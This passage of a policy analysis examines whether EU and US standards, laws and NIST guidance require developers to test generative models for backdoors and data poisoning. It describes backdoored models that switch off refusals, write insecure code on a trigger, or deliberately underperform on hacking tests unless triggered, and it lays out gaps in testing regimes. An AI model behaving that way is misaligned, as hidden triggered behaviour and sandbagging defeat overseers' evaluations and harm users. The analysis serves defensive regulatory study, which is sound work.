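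ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) has a more promising title, and the guide cites it under several of the testing provisions. Its catalogue includes techniques such as the "boundary attack" and "square attack", most of which come from research on image classifiers. They search for small changes to an input that cause a model to make mistakes. Such a search is unlikely to find a backdoor trigger like the name of an invented freight company.

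The report also describes criteria for judging how thorough a test is, including neuron coverage, the share of a model's neurons that the test inputs activate. Measuring coverage might help somewhat against Lazarus, the weight-editing technique that hides a trigger in rarely active neurons, because testers could see from low coverage that parts of the model had stayed inactive. But many neurons in a large model will stay inactive for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and activating a neuron does not show what it does.

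ETSI's mitigation report lists countermeasures to threats including poisoning and backdoors, and a developer could adopt some of them without testing for a backdoor. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) is the most recent of these ETSI reports and the only one devoted to generative models. It mainly covers harmful content and misuse, such as deepfakes, spam, disinformation and malicious code. Its chapter on intellectual property has a clause on "Purposeful Data Poisoning", and its reference list includes an article about artists who sabotage image generators in revenge.

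There is a good case for leaving all this to other documents. A baseline standard has to suit a hospital's appointment chatbot as well as a large language model, and no single test would be right for both. Researchers also revise their detection methods faster than standards bodies revise their texts. Attackers might already have learned to evade a method written into the standard, and passing the test would then be misleading. On this view, EN 304 223 does enough by requiring a security assessment, and ETSI can put the details into guidance that is easier to update. The words "if at all" also suggest the drafters doubted whether anyone could reliably find poisoned data, in which case keeping records is a sensible second best.

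This is a convincing reason to leave out a method and a pass mark, but a much weaker reason not to mention the search at all. Provision 5.2.5-4 already names something to look for, outputs that allow reverse engineering, and leaves the techniques to the guide. The drafters could have added a similar sentence recommending that developers look for harmful behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. ETSI knew about the threat, since its problem statement has a separate clause on backdoor attacks.

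The defence also relies on the companion documents for the details, which they do not yet provide for generative models. For now, a developer could test a language model for jailbreaks and memorised data but not for backdoors, and still meet the standard's testing requirements.

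## What European Union law requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legally binding on developers, unlike a voluntary standard such as EN 304 223. It has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The rules for a system depend mainly on its purpose, and the strictest design rules apply to purposes the Act classes as high-risk. The rules for a general-purpose model depend mainly on how capable it is. Only the high-risk rules include an explicit duty concerning poisoning, and they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

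### Article 15 and the duty to detect poisoning

Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). The paragraph also lists model flaws, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to fool the model, but it does not mention backdoors. This description is based on the European Commission's *Article 15*, a copy of the text from before the 2026 amendments.

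Of the five verbs, "detect" comes closest to a duty to test, but it applies to attacks on the data or on a pre-trained component, not to hidden behaviour in the finished model. A company that trains its own model could screen incoming data for suspicious examples, log who changed the dataset, and argue that it had detection measures in place. That argument is weaker for a company that builds on somebody else's model, because it must either examine that model or rely on the supplier's word.

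"Where appropriate" gives providers some discretion. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the paragraph, since the solutions must suit the risks and circumstances. A provider whose system was trained only on its own well-guarded records might reasonably do little about poisoning, but doing little would be harder to justify for a provider that relies on a model trained on web text.

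The AI Act's definition of model poisoning is narrower than NIST's. It covers a backdoored base model or adapter, but not a direct edit to the stored weights of a finished model, as in Microsoft's Lazarus technique. To address such an edit, a regulator would have to rely on the general duty of resilience, which concerns attacks by an "unauthorised third party". That phrase hardly describes an employee with permission to change the weights or a provider that plants a backdoor in its own product.

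Article 9 of the Act separately requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. The compliance checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, therefore treats test reports as evidence, including reports on how the system performs under "difficult or imperfect conditions". Tests under such conditions would rarely include a backdoor's trigger.

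The Act does little to supply a better test. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity, the part of Article 15 that deals with poisoning.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), names backdoors in its guide to the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The guide warns that backdoors in models can seriously threaten people's rights and freedoms. It lists data poisoning as one way to insert them, but it also uses the word for ordinary software weaknesses that enter through malicious libraries. Although the guide has no legal force, it indicates that a national regulator sees backdoors as part of the poisoning problem in Article 15, which would make it harder for a provider in Spain to claim that the threat lay outside the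 article.

### Which generative models are high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or if its purpose is in a listed sensitive area, such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education, access to public benefits or law enforcement. AESIA's guide uses as examples an automatic system for granting aid and a system concerned with attendance at work.

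General chatbots, image generators and coding assistants normally fall outside the high-risk class. Article 15 would therefore not apply to the Northgate model, even if the insecure login pages it wrote let intruders into thousands of accounts. If a bank adapted the model to decide which applicants should get a loan, the resulting system would be high-risk. The bank would probably be its provider and so have to comply with Article 15, even though it had never seen the model's training data.

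The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, sets out how responsibility passes along the supply chain. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. The initial provider must then cooperate, which includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. The right to test is more useful to the bank than the right to information, because an honest supplier could disclose everything it knew and still not mention a backdoor that somebody else had planted.

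However, the initial provider has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A supplier can add such a statement to its terms of use, and the bank would then have to choose another supplier or take on the duties without help.

The rule for suppliers of models and other components does not contain that exception. Suppliers and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. It is unclear how this would work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer may not know who is using it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European regulation think tank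 CERRE, makes the more general point that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act lays down.

A buyer could use the written agreement to require a backdoor test or the access needed to run one. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may also recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers and providers, which could include a clause on poisoning.

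### The new dates and the missing harmonised standard

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties that were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026, no provider has to meet Article 15, though a company designing a loan system now would be unwise to ignore it.

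The delay also gives the standards bodies more time. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards at the Commission's request, are preparing a cybersecurity standard for the Act, prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft). If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 15 it covers. EN 304 223 is already a European Standard, but it would also need such a citation to have that effect under the Act. AESIA published its advice in December 2025 as a stopgap while the harmonised standards awaited approval.

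The draft standard prEN 18282 could settle most of what Article 15 leaves open. It could interpret "detect" as screening training data, or require providers to search the finished model as well. It could also set out separate steps for companies that build on a model whose training data they cannot inspect. These choices matter because a provider that followed a standard without a backdoor test could cite the presumption of conformity if a regulator later asked for such a test.

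### What every general-purpose model owes

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the higher threshold as under review.

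Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, these duties mainly concern paperwork. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to document the model, including its training and testing process and evaluation results, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must therefore record the tests they have run, but Article 53 does not require any particular test, so documentation truthfully stating that nobody looked for backdoors would be acceptable.

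The documentation could still help after an incident. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes a standard form that developers can use to document the source, scope and curation of their datasets. Developers who sign up to the form's terms must keep the documentation for at least ten years and protect it from unauthorised changes. They make no matching promise to protect the weights of an ordinary general-purpose model from such changes.

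Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold have fewer obligations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, they need not keep technical documentation or give it to companies that build on the model, provided that they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. Strangers download and adapt these models most freely, so the exemption removes records where a buyer has the least other evidence about a model's history.

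People who fine-tune a model seldom take on these duties, because they become providers of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Someone could therefore add a backdoor with a few hundred fine-tuning examples and publish the result without having any duties as a model provider. The original developer still has its duties if it offers the model only inside a product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system that it offers to others.

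### Whether "adversarial testing" includes backdoors

Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties under Article 55, whose opening paragraphs appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also assess possible systemic risks and their sources, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, providers should evaluate a model particularly before first placing it on the market.

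The Act does not define adversarial testing. Read broadly, the term covers testing a model the way an attacker would try to exploit it, and that includes an attacker who knows a hidden trigger. The duty to assess sources of risk covers those that arise during development, which is when poisoning usually happens. A backdoor's payload could also be serious enough to fall under this duty. It might remove a model's refusals to help with biological weapons, or make a widely used coding agent run an attacker's commands on many computers at once. Since *Sleeper Agents* appeared in 2024, no provider could claim that the possibility was unknown.

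The narrow reading starts from how developers generally use "adversarial testing", which is to mean red-teaming, where testers write hostile prompts and see whether the model complies. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while backdoors can exist in much smaller ones. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is a fifth of the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. A provider could add that no standardised protocol for finding backdoors exists, so the law cannot require providers to follow one.

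The ability to give real help with a biological weapon may be specific to advanced models even if the backdoor that releases it is not, which weakens the argument from model size. A provider that relies on refusals to keep such an ability out of reach has good reason to count a hidden way around them as a source of systemic risk. The broad reading is therefore better for such backdoors, but it does not extend to the Northgate backdoor, whose harm falls mostly on one company and its customers. The lack of a protocol remains a practical obstacle, because a provider that had done thorough red-teaming could plausibly claim to have met the state of the art.

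### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission refers providers to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, for more detail on these duties. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Under *Article 55*, providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

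The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers systemic risk, never uses the word "backdoor" and refers to data poisoning only once. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather "model-independent information" about each systemic risk, using methods "such as" web searches, literature reviews and reviews of training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. The glossary makes anything listed after "including" a minimum, but does not do the same for "such as". A signatory can therefore choose other methods from the list and leave its training data unreviewed under this measure.

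#### Model evaluations

Measure 3.2 is firmer. It commits signatories to evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours". A backdoor is an unexpected behaviour, so a tester who found one would have to take it seriously. But the measure does not require a search designed for conditional behaviour. The suggested methods include red-teaming and "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw in order to study it. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents were model organisms. A signatory could use model organisms to measure whether its evaluations find backdoors, but it could equally use them to study a different flaw.

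The appendices on evaluation would help anyone who decided to test for backdoors. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams will receive adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate, and to relevant training data. The appendix suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 adds independent external evaluators in most cases, which gives some protection against a dishonest insider. A signatory may go without them if it has searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

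Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the ability of relevant "misuse actors" to draw out what the model can do. Taken literally, this is demanding, because an attacker who planted a backdoor can use a single trigger phrase to draw out capabilities that a tester may never reach. In practice, testers can reduce the gap by fine-tuning the model or by testing a version without refusal training. This lets them measure how dangerous the model would be if a backdoor disabled its refusals, without having to find the backdoor.

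That method does not show whether the refusals in the released version can be trusted. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to assess how far their safety measures "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A backdoor that switches off refusals fits this wording well, and the wording is probably the chapter's best basis for requiring a search for backdoors. However, the appendix's examples are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, so a signatory that tested only for those could say it had done what the drafters intended.

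The chapter could also exempt a backdoored model from external evaluation. Under Appendix 2.2, a model is exempt if the signatory can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, it must, among other things, score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A backdoored model could easily meet these conditions, since the safety team would not know about the backdoor.

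#### Sabotage and insider threats

The chapter's clearest duty on tampering is in its security appendix, where Appendix 4.4 commits signatories to protect against insider threats. This includes "checking training data for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk of sabotage to model training and use (point 4). Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace this check only with another measure that achieves the same objective.

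The check would also catch some documents poisoned by outsiders, although it appears under the heading of insider threats. The glossary defines insider threats broadly, including senior management, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models. This definition comes closer than those from NIST and ETSI to covering a backdoor that serves someone at the top of the developer's organisation. Appendix 4.4 also requires background checks on people who might obtain read or write access to unreleased weights, and Appendix 4.3 limits how many people can access the weights directly.

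Most of the other security measures aim to prevent theft. Signatories will encrypt stored weights, keep a registry of the devices that hold them and raise an alert when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. These steps also make it harder to alter weights unnoticed, since an intruder must first gain access. But the chapter does not explicitly require signatories to verify that the weights they release are the ones training produced. ETSI's standard is stronger on this point because it provides for published hashes.

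The same focus on theft leaves a gap in who must comply. Commitment 6, which contains all the security measures, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but much less sense for sabotage, because a backdoor harms customers of a slightly weaker model just as much. A signatory whose model lags behind the best open one would still have to evaluate its own model, but could skip the data check in Appendix 4.4. The security duties also end when the developer publishes the weights.

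#### Updates and the decision to release

The chapter is stricter about updates than EN 304 223, which only recommends a new security test after a major change. A signatory must complete a full new assessment before releasing any deliberate change that undermines a model's safety case, such as further post-training that materially alters the model's behaviour. An update that adds a backdoor without visibly changing behaviour might not require a new assessment.

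Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, with a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests. A signatory could add a tier for backdoors, but the chapter does not require one. The table applies the five questions to each part of EU law.

| Question | Article 15(5): high-risk systems | Article 53: all general-purpose models | Article 55: models with systemic risk | Code of Practice: Safety and Security chapter |
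|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule name the threat? | Poisoning, but not backdoors | No | No | Poisoning and tampering, but not backdoors |
| Does it oblige anyone to take measures against the threat? | Yes, where appropriate, from December 2027 | No | Only through general duties on risk and cybersecurity | Yes, for signatories whose models are not exempt |
| Does it require testing before release? | Yes, through Article 9 | No, only a record of tests | Yes, read with the recitals | Yes |
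| Must that testing look for backdoors? | Not expressly | No | Arguably, if the payload poses a systemic risk | Not expressly, though Appendix 3.3 supports it |
| Does the rule give a method and a pass mark? | No, providers set their own thresholds | No | No | No, signatories set their own criteria |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, came out in January 2025, so its developer still has time to meet any duties that apply to it.

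Article 92 of the Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. On either ground, the AI Office could search a model for backdoors even if the provider had not done so. If the provider has signed the Code, it would be simpler to start by requesting the provider's records of the training-data check under Appendix 4.4, or of whatever measure it used instead.

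## What United States rules and guidance require

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, and no federal AI statute requires developers in general to test generative models for backdoors before release. Instead, there is NIST guidance, voluntary testing agreements with the government, a few state laws, and the conditions federal agencies attach to their purchases. Some NIST guidance is more specific about poisoning than anything in EU law, but developers can ignore it without penalty unless a contract or an agency has adopted it.

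### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the outcomes an organisation should reach under each. One outcome, MEASURE 2.7, is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the security and resilience of its AI system.

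The framework lists data poisoning among common security concerns. It also recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, but does not link this testing to data poisoning. A developer that tested its model only for jailbreaks and documented the results could reasonably claim to have met MEASURE 2.7. The framework also sets no common pass mark. Under MEASURE 2.6, which concerns safety, the remaining risk should not exceed the organisation's "risk tolerance", which each organisation sets for itself.

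### Suggested actions on poisoning and backdoors

In July 2024 NIST added *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), which lists suggested actions for the framework's outcomes. The profile includes data poisoning among the security risks of generative AI, and several of its suggested actions are relevant to backdoors.

NIST's most direct recommendation is MG-3.1-002, "Test GAI system value chain risks", where GAI stands for generative AI. NIST uses "value chain" to mean third-party components such as datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries. Data poisoning is the first example listed, so a bank that downloads a coding model is advised to test it for poisoning. ETSI's standard has no such recommendation. But the list also includes malware, labour practices and "geopolitical alignment". Nobody tests a supplier's labour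 practices by running its model, so "test" here must include reading documents and asking questions. The bank could therefore send its supplier a questionnaire about poisoned data and claim to have followed the recommendation.

MS-2.7-007 suggests red-teaming to assess resilience against a range of attacks, including prompt injection and data poisoning, which call for different exercises. A red team can try prompt injection on a finished model, but by then any poisoning of its training data has already happened, and testers who do not know the trigger will seldom find it. The profile does not specify whether red-teaming for data poisoning should target the finished model or the training process. It would be more useful for the red team to try to insert poisoned examples into the developer's own training pipeline and see whether anyone notices. This would also produce a known case of poisoning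 for checking the developer's detection methods.

MS-2.7-001 suggests applying "established security measures" to assess the likelihood and magnitude of threats "such as backdoors", compromised dependencies, eavesdropping and man-in-the-middle attacks (in which someone secretly intercepts a connection). Most of these terms come from conventional computer security, so an organisation could read "backdoors" in that sense and respond by scanning its software. The list also includes the theft of models and attacks specific to AI, so "backdoors" could also mean those in the model itself. Under that reading, the word "established" is a problem, because ordinary vulnerability scanners cannot find a behaviour stored in a model's weights.

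Action MP-4.1-007 suggests re-evaluating models that were fine-tuned or enhanced on top of third-party models, and MS-2.7-008 suggests verifying that fine-tuning has not compromised safety and security controls. Neither action specifies testing beyond ordinary inputs. MS-1.3-003 suggests keeping the people who run red-teaming and similar exercises separate from those who developed the model, which would make it harder for an employee who planted a backdoor to steer the tests away from it.

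NIST is more precise about other subjects. MS-2.7-005 suggests measuring the false positives and false negatives of content provenance methods such as watermarks, which help people identify AI-generated material, but NIST makes no similar suggestion for backdoor detectors. Two actions also list what to look for in training data. MS-2.6-002 covers bias, privacy violations and extremism, among other problems, and MG-3.1-004 covers intellectual property and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither list includes signs of poisoning.

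The profile's origins partly explain the imbalance. The public working group that informed it concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. As a result, "provenance" in the profile usually means where an image or text came from, and only occasionally where a model's training data came from.

For a developer without a reliable backdoor test, the most useful suggestion may be MS-1.1-009, which recommends documenting risks that the organisation cannot measure quantitatively and explaining why, for example because of technological limitations. A developer could follow it by recording that it had not been able to measure the risk of a backdoor. Buyers could ask for that record and would learn more from it than from a security report that omitted backdoors, although the developer is not required to write it.

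### The taxonomy and the guidance on secure development

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, numbered AI 100-2, describes backdoors in much more detail than the profile, but it states that it does not establish a legal requirement or a "defense under any law". A developer sued by a customer over a backdoor could cite the taxonomy as evidence of good practice, but it would not in itself protect the developer. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because that depends too much on the application.

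Developers have few defences against backdoors that they can rely on. Researchers seldom test defences under the same assumptions, so results from different papers often can't be compared. This would make it difficult for NIST to endorse one detection method over another. NIST takes part in TrojAI, a government research programme that develops methods for detecting planted trojans but does not certify models.

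Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application around it to limit the damage. For the Northgate model, a separate program could check every login page for missing safeguards before the bank uses the page. This check wouldn't require knowing the trigger, but it would work only for payloads the bank had thought of. Vassilev and colleagues support testing before release because it can make attacks harder, but they advise organisations in high-stakes settings to consider other measures too.

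The taxonomy also gives a reason to be careful about which copy of a model the tests cover. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation. A developer that tested only the full-precision version and shipped the quantised one would not have tested the model its customers run.

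NIST's guidance for software developers comes closest to a checklist. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's general framework for secure software to AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI*, it is intended for those who produce models, those who build systems on them and those who buy the systems. Its recommended tasks include analysing data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for training, testing or fine-tuning, and protecting model weights from unauthorised modification. It also recommends scanning and thoroughly testing acquired models for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use.

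These tasks cover more of the ways a backdoor can enter a model than the EU's Article 15 does, because they include direct edits to stored weights. The advice to test acquired models is also easier to apply to backdoors than a general duty to assess security. However, "malicious content" is vague. It certainly includes executable code hidden in a model file, and a developer might reasonably test only for that, because tools for finding such code already exist.

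From 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to obtain statements from software suppliers that they followed certain practices in the general framework. In January 2026, OMB withdrew that requirement and left the decision to each agency. An agency could still make the AI guidance a condition of a contract, which would bind the supplier to its recommendations.

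### Drafts on AI security controls

Two newer NIST projects could have more influence. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use, to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Only the first of these is relevant to a backdoor in an organisation's own model. Like the framework, the profile is voluntary.

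NIST announced the other project in a concept paper in August 2025. It would produce "control overlays" for AI. An overlay adapts NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system. Federal agencies have to apply controls from that catalogue to their information systems. If NIST put a backdoor test into an overlay for generative AI, and an agency adopted it, the agency would have to run the test or get the results from its supplier. Of the NIST projects, this seems the most practical way to make a recommendation binding without a new statute. But a concept paper or draft is not binding, and an overlay could leave the choice of test to the agency.

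The table applies the five questions to the four NIST documents that are already final.

| Document | Is the threat named? | Are there measures against it? | Testing before release? | A search for backdoors? | Method and pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Poisoning | Only in general terms | Recommended | No | No |
| AI 600-1, by NIST | Poisoning and backdoors | Suggested | Suggested | Partly, under MG-3.1-002 and MS-2.7-001 | No |
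| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Poisoning and backdoors | Described, with their limits | Supported as one measure among several | Research methods described | No |
| SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues | Poisoning and tampering | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for "malicious content" in acquired models | No |

### Whether developers test without a duty

Developers could search for backdoors without being required to. In October 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on how commercial developers train and test generative models. Several developers told the GAO that they used red-teaming for risks related to autonomous replication, weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. They did not list backdoors, though a developer that tested for them might have counted this as cybersecurity.

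GAO described data poisoning as difficult to detect. Its list of possible defences includes data cleaning, access controls and performance benchmarking, though benchmarking would miss a backdoor. The developers did not describe in detail their training data or how they curate it, so GAO could not judge whether the curation worked. The report is two years old, and some developers may have changed their practices since. It still illustrates that outsiders cannot tell who follows voluntary guidance.

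### What CAISI tests under its agreements

The government can also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release.

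Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testers measured how well the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. They also tested how well Claude's safeguards withstood jailbreaks. These tests show what a user can get a model to do, but they were not designed to find a hidden condition under which a model would act against its user.

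Access before release would be valuable for a backdoor search because the developer could still retrain or withhold the model. But a useful search might also need white-box access and training records, which may not come with access to a working model.

### Foreign models and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the Commerce Department, through CAISI, to evaluate security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that could arise from using adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, including backdoors and other malicious behaviour. This is the clearest official instruction in the United States to look for backdoors in models, but it applies to a government body, not to developers. It also covers only foreign systems, although an outsider who plants documents on the public web could poison an American model just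 as easily.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in autumn 2025, shows how it began to act on the plan. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its security tests measured jailbreaking and agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which hidden instructions divert an agent from its task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the American ones. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models.

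Neither result is evidence of a backdoor, since a model can be easy to hijack or jailbreak without anyone having planted one. CAISI also tested how often the models repeated inaccurate narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. This is closer to a test for conditional behaviour because it examines particular topics. But the testers chose the topics in advance and looked at the political content of the answers, so they would not have noticed a change in the quality of computer code.

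CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet, which came out two months later, used a method that CAISI could adopt. The researchers kept the programming task the same, varied the political context and counted the vulnerabilities in the code. This method can find an effect only if testers guess roughly what triggers it, but it would address the Action Plan more directly than a jailbreak benchmark would. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents and listed backdoor attacks among the threats.

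### The August 2026 framework for testing hacking ability

The newest federal testing scheme assesses whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, not whether they contain backdoors. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 under President Trump's executive order of 2 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government invites developers to submit their models for assessment before wide release but does not require them to. The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, which focused attention on what models can do to others.

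In a test of hacking ability, evaluators usually give the model a simulated network or vulnerable software and record how far it gets. They want to draw out the model's full ability, and they know in advance what counts as success. In a backdoor test, the evaluators know neither the trigger nor the payload. They look for a difference between the model's behaviour in ordinary use and its behaviour in some unknown circumstance.

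A model's hacking skill therefore doesn't show whether it has a backdoor. A frontier model that nobody has tampered with may be extremely good at breaking into networks. The Northgate model may be very bad at it and still leave its customers open to attack, because writing a login page without a safety check takes no hacking skill. An attacker could also train a capable model to perform poorly at hacking unless a trigger appeared in its input, in which case the federal test would underestimate its ability.

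The two problems also call for different responses. A developer that finds its model is dangerously good at hacking can restrict who uses it or block certain requests. If it finds a backdoor, it may have to discard the weights and investigate its own staff and data. Some resources, such as secure test facilities and early access to models, could serve both kinds of testing. But passing the hacking assessment would not give a developer grounds to tell customers that its model is free of tampering.

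### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and whether they use outside evaluators.

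The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Modification includes an employee or intruder editing the weights to add a backdoor. The EU's Code of Practice concentrates more on theft. But the California duty concerns security practices, so a developer could meet it with access controls and logs without testing the finished model for tampering. The duty also does not cover poisoned training data, which changes the weights through the developer's own authorised training.

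SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Northgate backdoor would fall well short of that threshold, but a backdoor that made a popular coding agent attack thousands of companies might qualify. A developer that took the threat seriously could include a search for such a backdoor in its published framework. The search would then be enforceable, because the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. This gives developers some incentive to be vague, since a developer that never commits to a backdoor test cannot be penalized for breaking that commitment.

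The reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as such an incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a backdoor before it hurt anyone would not have to report it on that ground.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Like SB 53, the Act relies on developers' own published frameworks and does not prescribe a test for backdoors.

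Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have helped developers defend themselves against some injury lawsuits. The bill did not require a backdoor test, but a certifying organisation could have made one a condition of certification.

### Federal purchasing and defence

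An OMB memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A general coding assistant would usually fall outside this requirement, as it would outside the EU's high-risk category.

OMB anticipated that agencies would often buy AI without access to the model or its data. Its memorandum allows these agencies to test the service by querying it and observing the outputs. This is reasonable for testing accuracy, but a hidden trigger is particularly hard to find with only black-box access. The memorandum focuses on how the system is likely to perform in actual use and does not require a search for planted behaviour. Agencies can also waive the testing requirement in some circumstances.

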